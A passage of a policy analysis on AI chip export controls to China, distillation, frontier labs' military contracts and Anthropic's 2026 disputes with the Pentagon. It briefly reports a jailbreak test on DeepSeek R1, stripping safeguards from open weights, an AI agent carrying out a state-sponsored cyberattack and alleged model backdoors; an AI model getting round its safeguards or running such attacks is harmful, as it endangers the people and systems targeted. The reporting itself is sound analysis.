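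A sceptic could read the same facts as evidence that chips matter less than Anthropic thinks, or that Chinese engineers make better use of them. Anthropic replies that researchers find efficient methods by running experiments, which requires chips. Its best evidence is that executives at leading Chinese labs call the shortage of compute a main constraint and blame export controls for it, though they have little to gain from telling Washington that its policy works. But Anthropic doesn't estimate how much of China's progress comes from smuggled or rented chips, from distillation and from skill, so readers can't easily judge how far China would fall back if the loopholes closed.

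Anthropic says that closing the loopholes may lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with the average of seven months that Epoch AI measured, but it doesn't show how it reached that range. It is clearer about how the extra months could help. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, which can find and combine software flaws on its own. Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. A two-year lead would give defenders that long to repair their systems before China had an equally capable model.

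Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Smugglers can move finished chips, but a country that wants to make its own needs a full set of specialised machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines required for the most advanced chips, and China cannot legally buy them. Chhabra wanted the United States and its allies to ban exports of more kinds of equipment to all of China and to stop servicing machines already in Chinese factories.

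He also told the senators that "the race is ours to lose". Five months later, Anthropic objected to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. Without one, the United States would have to renew its lead with every generation of models, and the controls would have no natural end.

The government has followed only part of this advice. Chhabra urged it to keep H200-class chips out of China, but Trump announced the sales that same month. The November 2026 rule closed much of the remote access loophole. It also scrapped the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, although Anthropic had asked in 2025 for export limits on some of them.

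### Distillation and the ownership ban

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. Developers often distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic complains that Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect answers from American models and train on them, which it calls industrial espionage. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also condemned the practice.

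The US government responded quickly to the complaint. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a memo on distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to address it. Anthropic calls distillation attacks "illicit" but suggests that Congress clarify that they are illegal, which implies that the law is less settled than that word makes it sound.

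The security argument is that copying helps Chinese labs get round their shortage of chips. But a copied model also competes with the original at a fraction of the cost, and would even if an American start-up had made it. The complaint is also in tension with the labs' defence of training on other people's books and articles without permission. The labs can reply that the copiers used fraudulent accounts, but that concerns how the copiers got access, while writers object to the copying itself.

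In September 2025 Anthropic tightened its own rules on who may use Claude. It already refused service in China and some other regions, and it now refuses companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by companies based in those regions. A software firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent company is barred even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. Chhabra gave two reasons. The first was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with the military and intelligence services, and some had set up foreign subsidiaries through which they could use American AI freely. The second, which is as much about market share as about security, was that Anthropic didn't want American AI to help Chinese platforms win customers around the world.

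Chhabra said that the ban put national security ahead of Anthropic's "near-term profit interest", but he did not tell the senators how much revenue the company gave up. Even so, voluntarily refusing to sell is better evidence of conviction than asking the government to restrict another company's sales. The ban also has commercial benefits. It turns away some customers who might distil Claude, and Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting access to frontier models across the industry, which would stop OpenAI and Google from serving the customers Anthropic had given up. The government has since restricted American models on security grounds in a way Anthropic did not want. In June 2026, it ordered the company to shut down its own two most powerful models (The Next Web, 2026).

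The ban provides limited security because a spy agency willing to hide its identity is harder to exclude than a business that states its ownership honestly. In the same month that Anthropic introduced the ban, it detected what it believed to be a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

The ban also fails the access test of benefiting humanity, since it excludes people based on who owns their employer. Chhabra expressed regret about this and called well-intentioned Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers "another victim" of their government's authoritarian system. Chinese law may explain why Anthropic distrusts companies under Beijing's control, but Anthropic chose to exclude all of them, including those with no link to the military.

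### Nvidia's case for selling

Jensen Huang claims the same goal as Anthropic. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America "must win the global AI competition" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He said the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology.

Two days earlier, Huang had explained to members of the House how sales to China fit that goal. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he wrote that a ban on all chip sales would push China to expand its own chip industry. Chinese developers who buy from Nvidia write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and would have to adapt them to use another company's chips. Huang expects this to keep them dependent on American technology. Developers who cannot buy from Nvidia turn to suppliers such as Huawei, which then gains the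 money and experience to compete with Nvidia in other countries. Huang accepted that security requires some limits on sales.

One weakness in this argument is that a supplier gains leverage over a dependent customer only if it is willing to cut off supply, and Huang has spent years arguing against that. Chhabra also doubted that China's leaders would tolerate lasting dependence, because their economic strategy aims to free China from foreign inputs while making other countries rely on Chinese goods. Anthropic pointed out that Beijing began its main programmes to support chipmakers years before the export controls. That undermines any claim that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency, although they could still have sped it up by giving Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

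The two companies also make opposite predictions about Huawei's exports. Huang expects Huawei to grow stronger abroad if it has the Chinese market to itself. Anthropic warns that American chips could meet demand inside China and leave more of Huawei's for export. Which prediction is right depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or of factory capacity. If it can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales in China take little business from it and mostly add to Chinese labs' computing power. Anthropic's figures on Huawei's low output and China's lack of advanced machines suggest that capacity is the tighter limit for now.

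Anthropic and Nvidia also weigh the near and distant future differently. A chip sold to China can be used to train a model the same year, while any benefit from keeping China dependent on American chips would build up slowly. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so it cares most about the chips that Chinese labs can get before then. Nvidia's case is stronger if AI changes the balance of power over decades, because a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry would then have time to affect that balance.

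Nvidia has a financial interest in exporting chips to China. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. The Next Web reported that China, including Hong Kong, supplied about 9% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2026 financial year, down from 13% a year earlier. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, after Huang lobbied for months to get the rules eased.

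Nvidia then stopped those shipments, although it still had permission to make them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt without giving a reason during the 11 days between Huang's resignation over his personal conduct and his reinstatement. Nvidia's new board chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported.

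Smuggling had also damaged Huang's credibility in Congress. In March 2026 two senators, Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican Jim Banks, asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether his remarks about smuggling had misled officials into granting licences (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). At the December hearing, Huang said he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

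The White House had accepted a version of Nvidia's argument when it approved the H200 sales, but the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee did not. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes opening statements in which the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that the door to China be "slammed shut" and Warren accused Huang of putting national security at risk to boost Nvidia's profits. Huang's written statement to the Senate left out the explicit case for selling to China that he had made to the House. He wrote that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully".

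### Open-weight models as a security argument

Huang also told the Senate that open models are important to "America's freedom to innovate" and help researchers examine AI and improve its safety. Meta and Microsoft, which signed Nvidia's July 2026 letter, also supported open models. In 2025, Meta worried that if America restricted its open models, developers around the world would build on Chinese ones instead.

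That is plausible as an account of commercial influence, but developers can't control who benefits from a model that anyone can download for free. A Chinese lab that cannot buy an H200 can still download an American open-weight model, and Chinese military researchers have already used Meta's Llama. Anthropic adds that users can remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights. It cites a test by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. The result shows that R1 had weak safeguards, but not how much of the problem comes from openness. Anthropic's point about removing safeguards would also apply to American open models, but its 2028 proposals don't include restricting them.

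Each company's position on openness suits its business. Meta gets wide distribution for its models, and Microsoft can rent out the computing power to run them. Nvidia gains because anyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it. *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* (Ahmed, 2026) linked Huang's support for open-weight AI to keeping CUDA relevant. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free alternatives threaten its prices.

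### Who gains when Chinese labs lack chips

American labs benefit in two ways from controls on chip exports. Their Chinese competitors train weaker models and can serve fewer customers, which matters most in countries where both sides sell. Chips are also scarce, so Nvidia can use factory capacity and memory for American orders instead of Chinese ones. Anthropic, which trains models on Nvidia chips, stands to gain from both. In his Senate statement, Huang offered American buyers some of the second benefit without a ban, saying that America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to buy more of them than any other country.

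OpenAI and Google would also gain from a chip shortage in China, but their March 2025 requests differed from Anthropic's. OpenAI proposed bans on Chinese models, which would have directly protected its own market. Google preferred "balanced" controls, which fits its cloud business, because strict controls could weaken its rivals but also make it lose foreign customers.

The details of the November 2026 rule matter more to companies like Google and Microsoft than the general argument about China. The exemption for American companies may let them send chips to their own data centres in Malaysia or Brazil without the licence that a local competitor would need, but they would still face the limits on serving large Chinese customers. Anthropic sells neither chips nor data centre capacity, so it can support strict export controls with less risk to its own sales than Google, Microsoft or Nvidia.

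## Military contracts and the rules on military use

While the frontier labs argued over what to sell China, they also began selling their models to the US military, and several had to change their rules first. Google had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and OpenAI and Meta had banned all military use of their models. By February 2025, Google and OpenAI had removed those restrictions, Meta had made an exception for the US government, and Anthropic had started supplying defence agencies.

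### Project Maven and Google's pledge

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 so that technology companies could help it use AI to find targets and produce other battlefield intelligence. Google, its main industry partner, worked on software that analysed images from drones. The company pulled out a year later after thousands of employees protested (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). Some staff who opposed the work quit, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

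In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that the company called "concrete standards" for its research and business decisions. Google ruled out weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone do so. It also ruled out surveillance that broke "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

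Fortune (2018) pointed out that Pichai had not specified which weapons or norms he meant. The phrase "principal purpose" was open to dispute, even for Maven. Software that recognises vehicles in drone footage can help plan an air strike or count the trucks in a refugee convoy, so Google could have denied that the software's main purpose was to hurt anyone.

### How the labs opened to the military

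OpenAI's usage policy used to prohibit both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January 2024 OpenAI dropped the military ban. It kept a general rule against using its service "to harm yourself or others", which still covered developing or using weapons. OpenAI didn't announce the change, but The Intercept reported it two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

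OpenAI said it wanted clarity. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and a spokesperson quoted by Verdict said it was unclear whether the old policy allowed that. This would explain an exception for defensive work, but not why OpenAI removed the whole category. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, noted that the change could open a lucrative market, since the military could now use OpenAI's models to interpret data or write software. According to OODA Loop's summary, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the new language vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it.

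In October 2024, on the day the Biden White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI made a more ambitious argument. OpenAI (2024) wrote that democracies "should continue to take the lead in AI development" and that supporting American and allied efforts was essential to its mission of sharing AI's benefits widely. It also said that its policies still prohibited using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

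Meta followed in November, exempting American defence agencies and their contractors from the ban on military and warfare uses in its Llama licence. The ban remained for most users. Meta argued that the democratic world would be better off if American open models beat Chinese ones. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese military researchers had used Llama, which suggests that the ban had mainly restrained those willing to obey it, including American contractors.

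Anthropic made a narrower change, letting selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence while keeping its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. In November 2024 it then announced a partnership with the data analytics company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. Its stated reason was that officials would be able to process large amounts of data and make better-informed decisions.

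Fortune (2024) described the labs' turn to defence work as remarkable for an industry that until recently had treated it as taboo.

In February 2025 Google deleted its promises on weapons and surveillance. Its revised policy promises responsible development that respects "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", according to Al Jazeera's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons, surveillance*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in *Responsible AI* (2025), a blog post about the new principles, that AI had become a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones. They also described a "global competition" for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead it, as Fortune (2025) reported. Their wording was close to that of OpenAI, which a few months before had wanted AI development guided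 by "freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". Google used "equality" instead of "fairness".

The post did not explain why Google had dropped the pledge, and Senator Markey's office complained about this in a letter to the company. The general-purpose argument is weak on its own, because under the 2018 principles Google already had to consider whether it was providing a general-purpose tool or building something for a particular customer. Google could have sold the Pentagon ordinary software and kept its promise not to build weapons. Of all the labs' rules, that promise had come closest to the idea that AI should do no serious harm to any group, because it covered injury to anyone. The new wording allows Google to build technology meant to injure people, as long as it considers the use lawful.

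### How the Pentagon gets the models

Palantir took over Google's Maven contract. The project later produced the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web with AI tools that recommend targets. Toh and Mullins note that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. American forces have used the platform for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

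The platform's tools include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the Pentagon was already using Claude widely in early 2026 because Palantir was approved for classified work and Anthropic had integrated its systems with Palantir's. Court filings from June 2026 show that the military also ran a government version of xAI's Grok in the Maven Smart System during the war with Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said the system had supported strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

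The Pentagon also buys from the labs directly. In June 2025 its Chief Digital and AI Office awarded OpenAI a prototype contract worth up to $200 million, and on 14 July it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts of the same size. The total depends on whether the office takes up all its options, as Breaking Defense (2025) explained. The office wanted the labs to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI carries out a series of steps by itself, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that xAI announced a new government division along with its contract, while it was still in the news because Grok had praised Hitler.

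The contracts left open what the labs would build. At the Aspen Security Forum that week, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said that the Pentagon didn't know what it needed AI to do and that the labs had "a better insight" into it. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra agreed that this was the right approach. He said the initial contract basically asked the labs for their time and expertise to help work out what the military could do with AI (Aspen Security Forum, *Cracking the Code*, 2025).

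Most military staff use the models through GenAI.mil, a platform that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in December 2025. It began with Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT and Grok. By May 2026 the Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million users, though this figure doesn't measure the quality of the models' answers. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to Hegseth that the user count was the only evidence of success the Pentagon had offered when it announced its latest AI deals.

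In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy called for contracts that permit "any lawful use", with no company restrictions beyond those in statute, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). In May the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put their technology on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Anthropic had been the first lab on those networks, and a former Pentagon adviser told DefenseScoop (2026) that it had paved the way for the others. Anthropic was not on the list because its talks with the Pentagon had collapsed over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

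### What the contract files show

The labs and the Pentagon announced the 2025 contracts in very general terms. Google's announcement (Kelly, 2025) presented its contract as a continuation of the company's long collaboration with the Pentagon. The public also had fewer ways than usual to look up the details, because the Pentagon used a type of agreement that falls outside the normal procurement rules and doesn't have to appear on the government's spending website (Poulson).

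More details became public in September 2026, after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained over 400 pages of contract documents. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that all four labs had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The possible uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

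All four contracts also contain an information-sharing clause under which the lab and the Pentagon share data with each other. The labs also had to carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers their own future models might pose. According to the AI Now Institute, the contracts' stated reason for this is that frontier labs have "a clear vision of the next wave" of the technology.

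That is probably true, since nobody outside a lab knows as much about its unreleased models. But it makes the seller an adviser on the risks of its own product. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments instead. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the files show engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Her description fits the broad purposes in the contracts, but the released pages don't show which of those systems each company built.

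The most disputed passage in the files, from an amended version of OpenAI's contract, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" designed for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". Labs train models to refuse some requests, and the consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, will not rank targets for a drone strike. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final contract does not include it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

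The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the files is marked as a draft. But OpenAI's denial is specific, and the Pentagon's records staff may have made a mistake. Whether or not the denial is correct, the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refuses. This is partly reasonable, because an intelligence officer who asks about explosives shouldn't get the same answer as a teenager. Khlaaf took the phrase to mean few safeguards or none, and the visible text does not specify which kinds of request the model should stop refusing.

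Large parts of the files remain secret. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI signed the version of the contract that put its models on classified networks. That version has a section with the same heading as the disputed passage, but the Pentagon blacked out all the text in that section. The Pentagon promised The Intercept the correct version of the earlier document but gave no date. The Intercept was also still waiting for the other companies' agreements on classified use. Warren asked in July for the full terms of the eight deals announced in May, after the Pentagon had ignored earlier requests from Congress.

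### Whether money explains the change

If a lab received the full $200 million from its contract over two years, it would earn about $100 million a year. That is about 0.03% of the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company (about $350 billion), and about 1% of the annualized revenue OpenAI reported in June 2025 ($10 billion). Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised roughly 400 times the maximum value of its contract. The money might have mattered more to xAI, which was two years old and had much less revenue.

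OpenAI lifted its military ban almost a year and a half before it won a military contract, which also counts against the contracts themselves as the motive. But a company might change its rules to enter a market it expects to grow. Fortune suggested in 2024 that the enormous cost of developing AI was pushing the labs towards the Pentagon, which has a vast budget and signs contracts that can pay out over many years.

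The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, puts 2025 defence revenue at $903 million for Palantir and $912 million for the drone maker Anduril, a record for both. Matching Palantir's figure would add about 9% to OpenAI's mid-2025 revenue. Gledhill observes in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that AI is still a very small share of military spending but is growing quickly. Google also competes for a share of the Pentagon's much larger cloud computing budget, and a ban on weapons work might deter a customer there. Expected sales are therefore a plausible motive for OpenAI, and for Google if cloud contracts count, although the prototype contracts alone are too small to explain either decision.

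Access to the military is also valuable because a lab that helps the Pentagon decide what it needs can steer it towards things the lab is good at making. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for custom models trained on classified data, and at Aspen that July Mulligan again called for models built on government data for jobs with no commercial use. The "Mission Models" in the disputed document are models designed for national security. They may not be exactly what she had in mind, but OpenAI had asked for this kind of work before the Pentagon put it in writing.

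The labs also gain influence over the rules. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), says that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws. The negotiators then have a say that Congress and the public lack. The Brennan Center says industry leaders are taking a bigger role in policy on buying, testing and overseeing technology in which they have a financial stake. Some officials also take jobs at the labs, bringing their knowledge of how the Pentagon works.

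It is harder to show that military work protects AI companies from government action. When the Pentagon announced the May 2026 agreements, it said that it and the companies share a conviction that American AI leadership is "indispensable to national security", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Officials who believe this have a reason to hesitate before imposing new rules on a supplier or suing it. A supplier is also hard to replace once soldiers rely on it. Toh and Mullins cite reports that the military struggled to remove Claude from critical systems after the government blacklisted Anthropic. But Anthropic's usefulness to the military did not prevent the blacklisting.

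### What staff protests achieved

The Maven protest is still the clearest case of employees changing a lab's military policy. Because of it, the Pentagon lost its main partner on the project, and Google made a public promise that lasted more than six years. Maven continued, with Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon and smaller firms taking on parts of the work, and Google now supplies AI for classified use.

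In 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon (*Anthropic sues US over blacklisting*, 2026). They argued that mass surveillance with AI threatens democratic government and that current models are not reliable enough to decide by themselves whom to kill. They also warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage open debate about AI's risks. The brief did not stop Google and OpenAI from joining the classified deals in May. A federal judge overturned the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in August 2026, but it isn't clear that the brief made any difference.

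In 2018, Google's staff objected to helping the military find targets at all, while the 2026 brief concentrated on surveillance and on weapons that fire without a human decision. The brief's focus may only reflect the subject of the lawsuit. Employees had less leverage in 2026 than in 2018, because the Pentagon now has several suppliers and can carry on if one leaves.

### The companies' defence

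The labs' main defence is that democracies need armed forces with good AI because their rivals will have it. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that AI could help protect people, deter enemies and prevent wars. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, gives independent support for the premise about rivals. It reports that China sees AI as central to modern conflict and that its military has been looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems.

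But the same paper shows why needing good tools is different from needing them quickly. CNAS warns that a model can pass its tests and still pursue the wrong goal, and that this is more likely to cause trouble in war, where situations are new and enemies try to confuse the system. The Pentagon accepted that danger in its January 2026 strategy, which said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". At Aspen, Mulligan had advised starting with military healthcare rather than warfighting, which she thought needed more testing first. Eight months later, news reports linked Claude to systems that help identify targets in Iran.

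The labs also say taking part lets them set limits. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it wanted to help establish norms for military AI. After signing its classified deal in February 2026, it said the contract ruled out using its models to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or direct autonomous weapons. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, the company also said it controls how it deploys its models and that its own security-cleared staff work alongside government personnel.

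Those are real means of control if they work as OpenAI describes, but outsiders cannot check them while the terms stay secret. The Intercept reads the deal as permitting any use the government considers legal. If so, the limits are only as strict as the law, and Warren notes that no American law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. She adds that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information.

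A company that refuses military work limits only its own conduct. After Google withdrew from Maven, the military was still free to hire someone else. It is also debatable whether companies should set limits on military use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that one private company cannot control the US military's rules and policies. Khlaaf wants much stronger safeguards than Michael does, but also objects to companies making decisions in war that are the state's responsibility. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee military AI, which would cost more at first but make it less dependent on what its suppliers will agree to.

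## The 2026 conflicts between Anthropic and the US government

The US government used national security powers against Anthropic twice in 2026. In the first dispute, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Officials accused the company of withholding its technology from the military, and the Pentagon labelled it a security risk. In the second, officials accused Anthropic of releasing its technology too freely to the public, and the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using the company's two newest models.

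### The two limits

Anthropic had already loosened its rules for the Pentagon considerably. By January 2026, they allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The rules still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as they always had. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

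The surveillance limit was a response to a gap in the law. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but powerful AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so the limit protects only Americans, which is in tension with a mission to benefit humanity.

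He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, mainly because he thought today's models were not reliable enough and would endanger soldiers and civilians. But he accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

Neither limit prohibited using Claude to help people choose targets. In June 2026, Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such use would not have violated its limits. Amnesty International says the strike killed 156 people, including 120 children.

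Amodei, like the government, claimed to be protecting American security. He opened his statement with the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. He also said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

### What the Pentagon wanted

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits. Amodei spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

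The Pentagon had a serious democratic argument. Officials answer to an elected president and Congress for how the military fights, while nobody elected Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. If every supplier attached its own moral conditions, commanders would have to keep track of several companies' rules as well as the law.

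Armed forces also need tools that nobody can withdraw during an operation. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive, speaking to a military software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. A commander could reasonably hesitate to depend on such a company.

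Amodei answered part of this by agreeing that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The democratic argument is also weaker on questions that elected representatives have not decided. Since no American law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, "all lawful uses" leaves much of the decision to the department that wants to use them.

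### The supply chain risk designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated the company as a danger and the other Claude as essential. Amodei refused the terms on 26 February.

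The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that was trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and forbade military contractors from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

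A supply chain risk designation is a government finding that excludes a supplier from certain federal systems and contracts. Congress wrote the law that Hegseth relied on because it feared that the global trade in computer equipment had exposed military systems to attack. The law defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government had never applied the label to an American company.

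Hegseth's announcement went further than the law allowed. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic argued that a designation could cover a contractor's use of Claude on Pentagon work but not the contractor's other business. The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said they left the vast majority of customers unaffected. He offered to keep supplying Claude to the military at nominal cost during the transition.

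Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth had signed the designation, when he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". More than a hundred business clients contacted Anthropic with doubts after the announcements, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's deadline. Altman later admitted that rushing to announce it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company has the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI believed its contract had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

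The published wording lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the restriction doesn't apply where those rules don't require it. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon could not avoid them by loosening its policy later. But Anthropic had objected that existing law already permitted too much surveillance.

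On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement to ban deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. This addressed the gap Amodei had described and was a real concession by the Pentagon. The ban does not clearly cover analysis that unintentionally includes Americans' data. The agreement also excludes the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies, which would need a new contract to use OpenAI's services and could negotiate different terms.

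OpenAI relies heavily on technical controls. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. OpenAI can also update its classifiers, the programs in its safety system that detect forbidden uses.

OpenAI therefore kept more practical power to interfere than Anthropic, which could not alter or shut down a version of Claude that the military had installed. If the Pentagon mainly feared a supplier that could disable its tools, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. But OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had accepted "all lawful purposes" as the governing rule. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms.

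### What the courts decided

Hegseth had invoked two different statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases. It challenged one designation in a federal court in California on 9 March and the other in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit).

The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she thought the government was probably punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She declined to settle whether a company or the Pentagon should decide which uses of AI are safe, and wrote that everyone agreed the Pentagon could stop using Claude. But Trump's order would also have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from designing its website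 with Claude, and Hegseth's would have excluded a defence contractor whose customer service chatbot ran on it.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. Its judges said a suspension would make the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a major conflict. They decided only who should bear the risk while the case continued, and did not rule on whether the designation was legal. Anthropic therefore still could not supply the Pentagon's most sensitive systems, despite its win in California.

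Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael had written on 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Michael had warned that Claude might contain "backdoors" and that Anthropic could change or disable it during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that an installed model stays the same and that the company cannot access it or read the military's prompts. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

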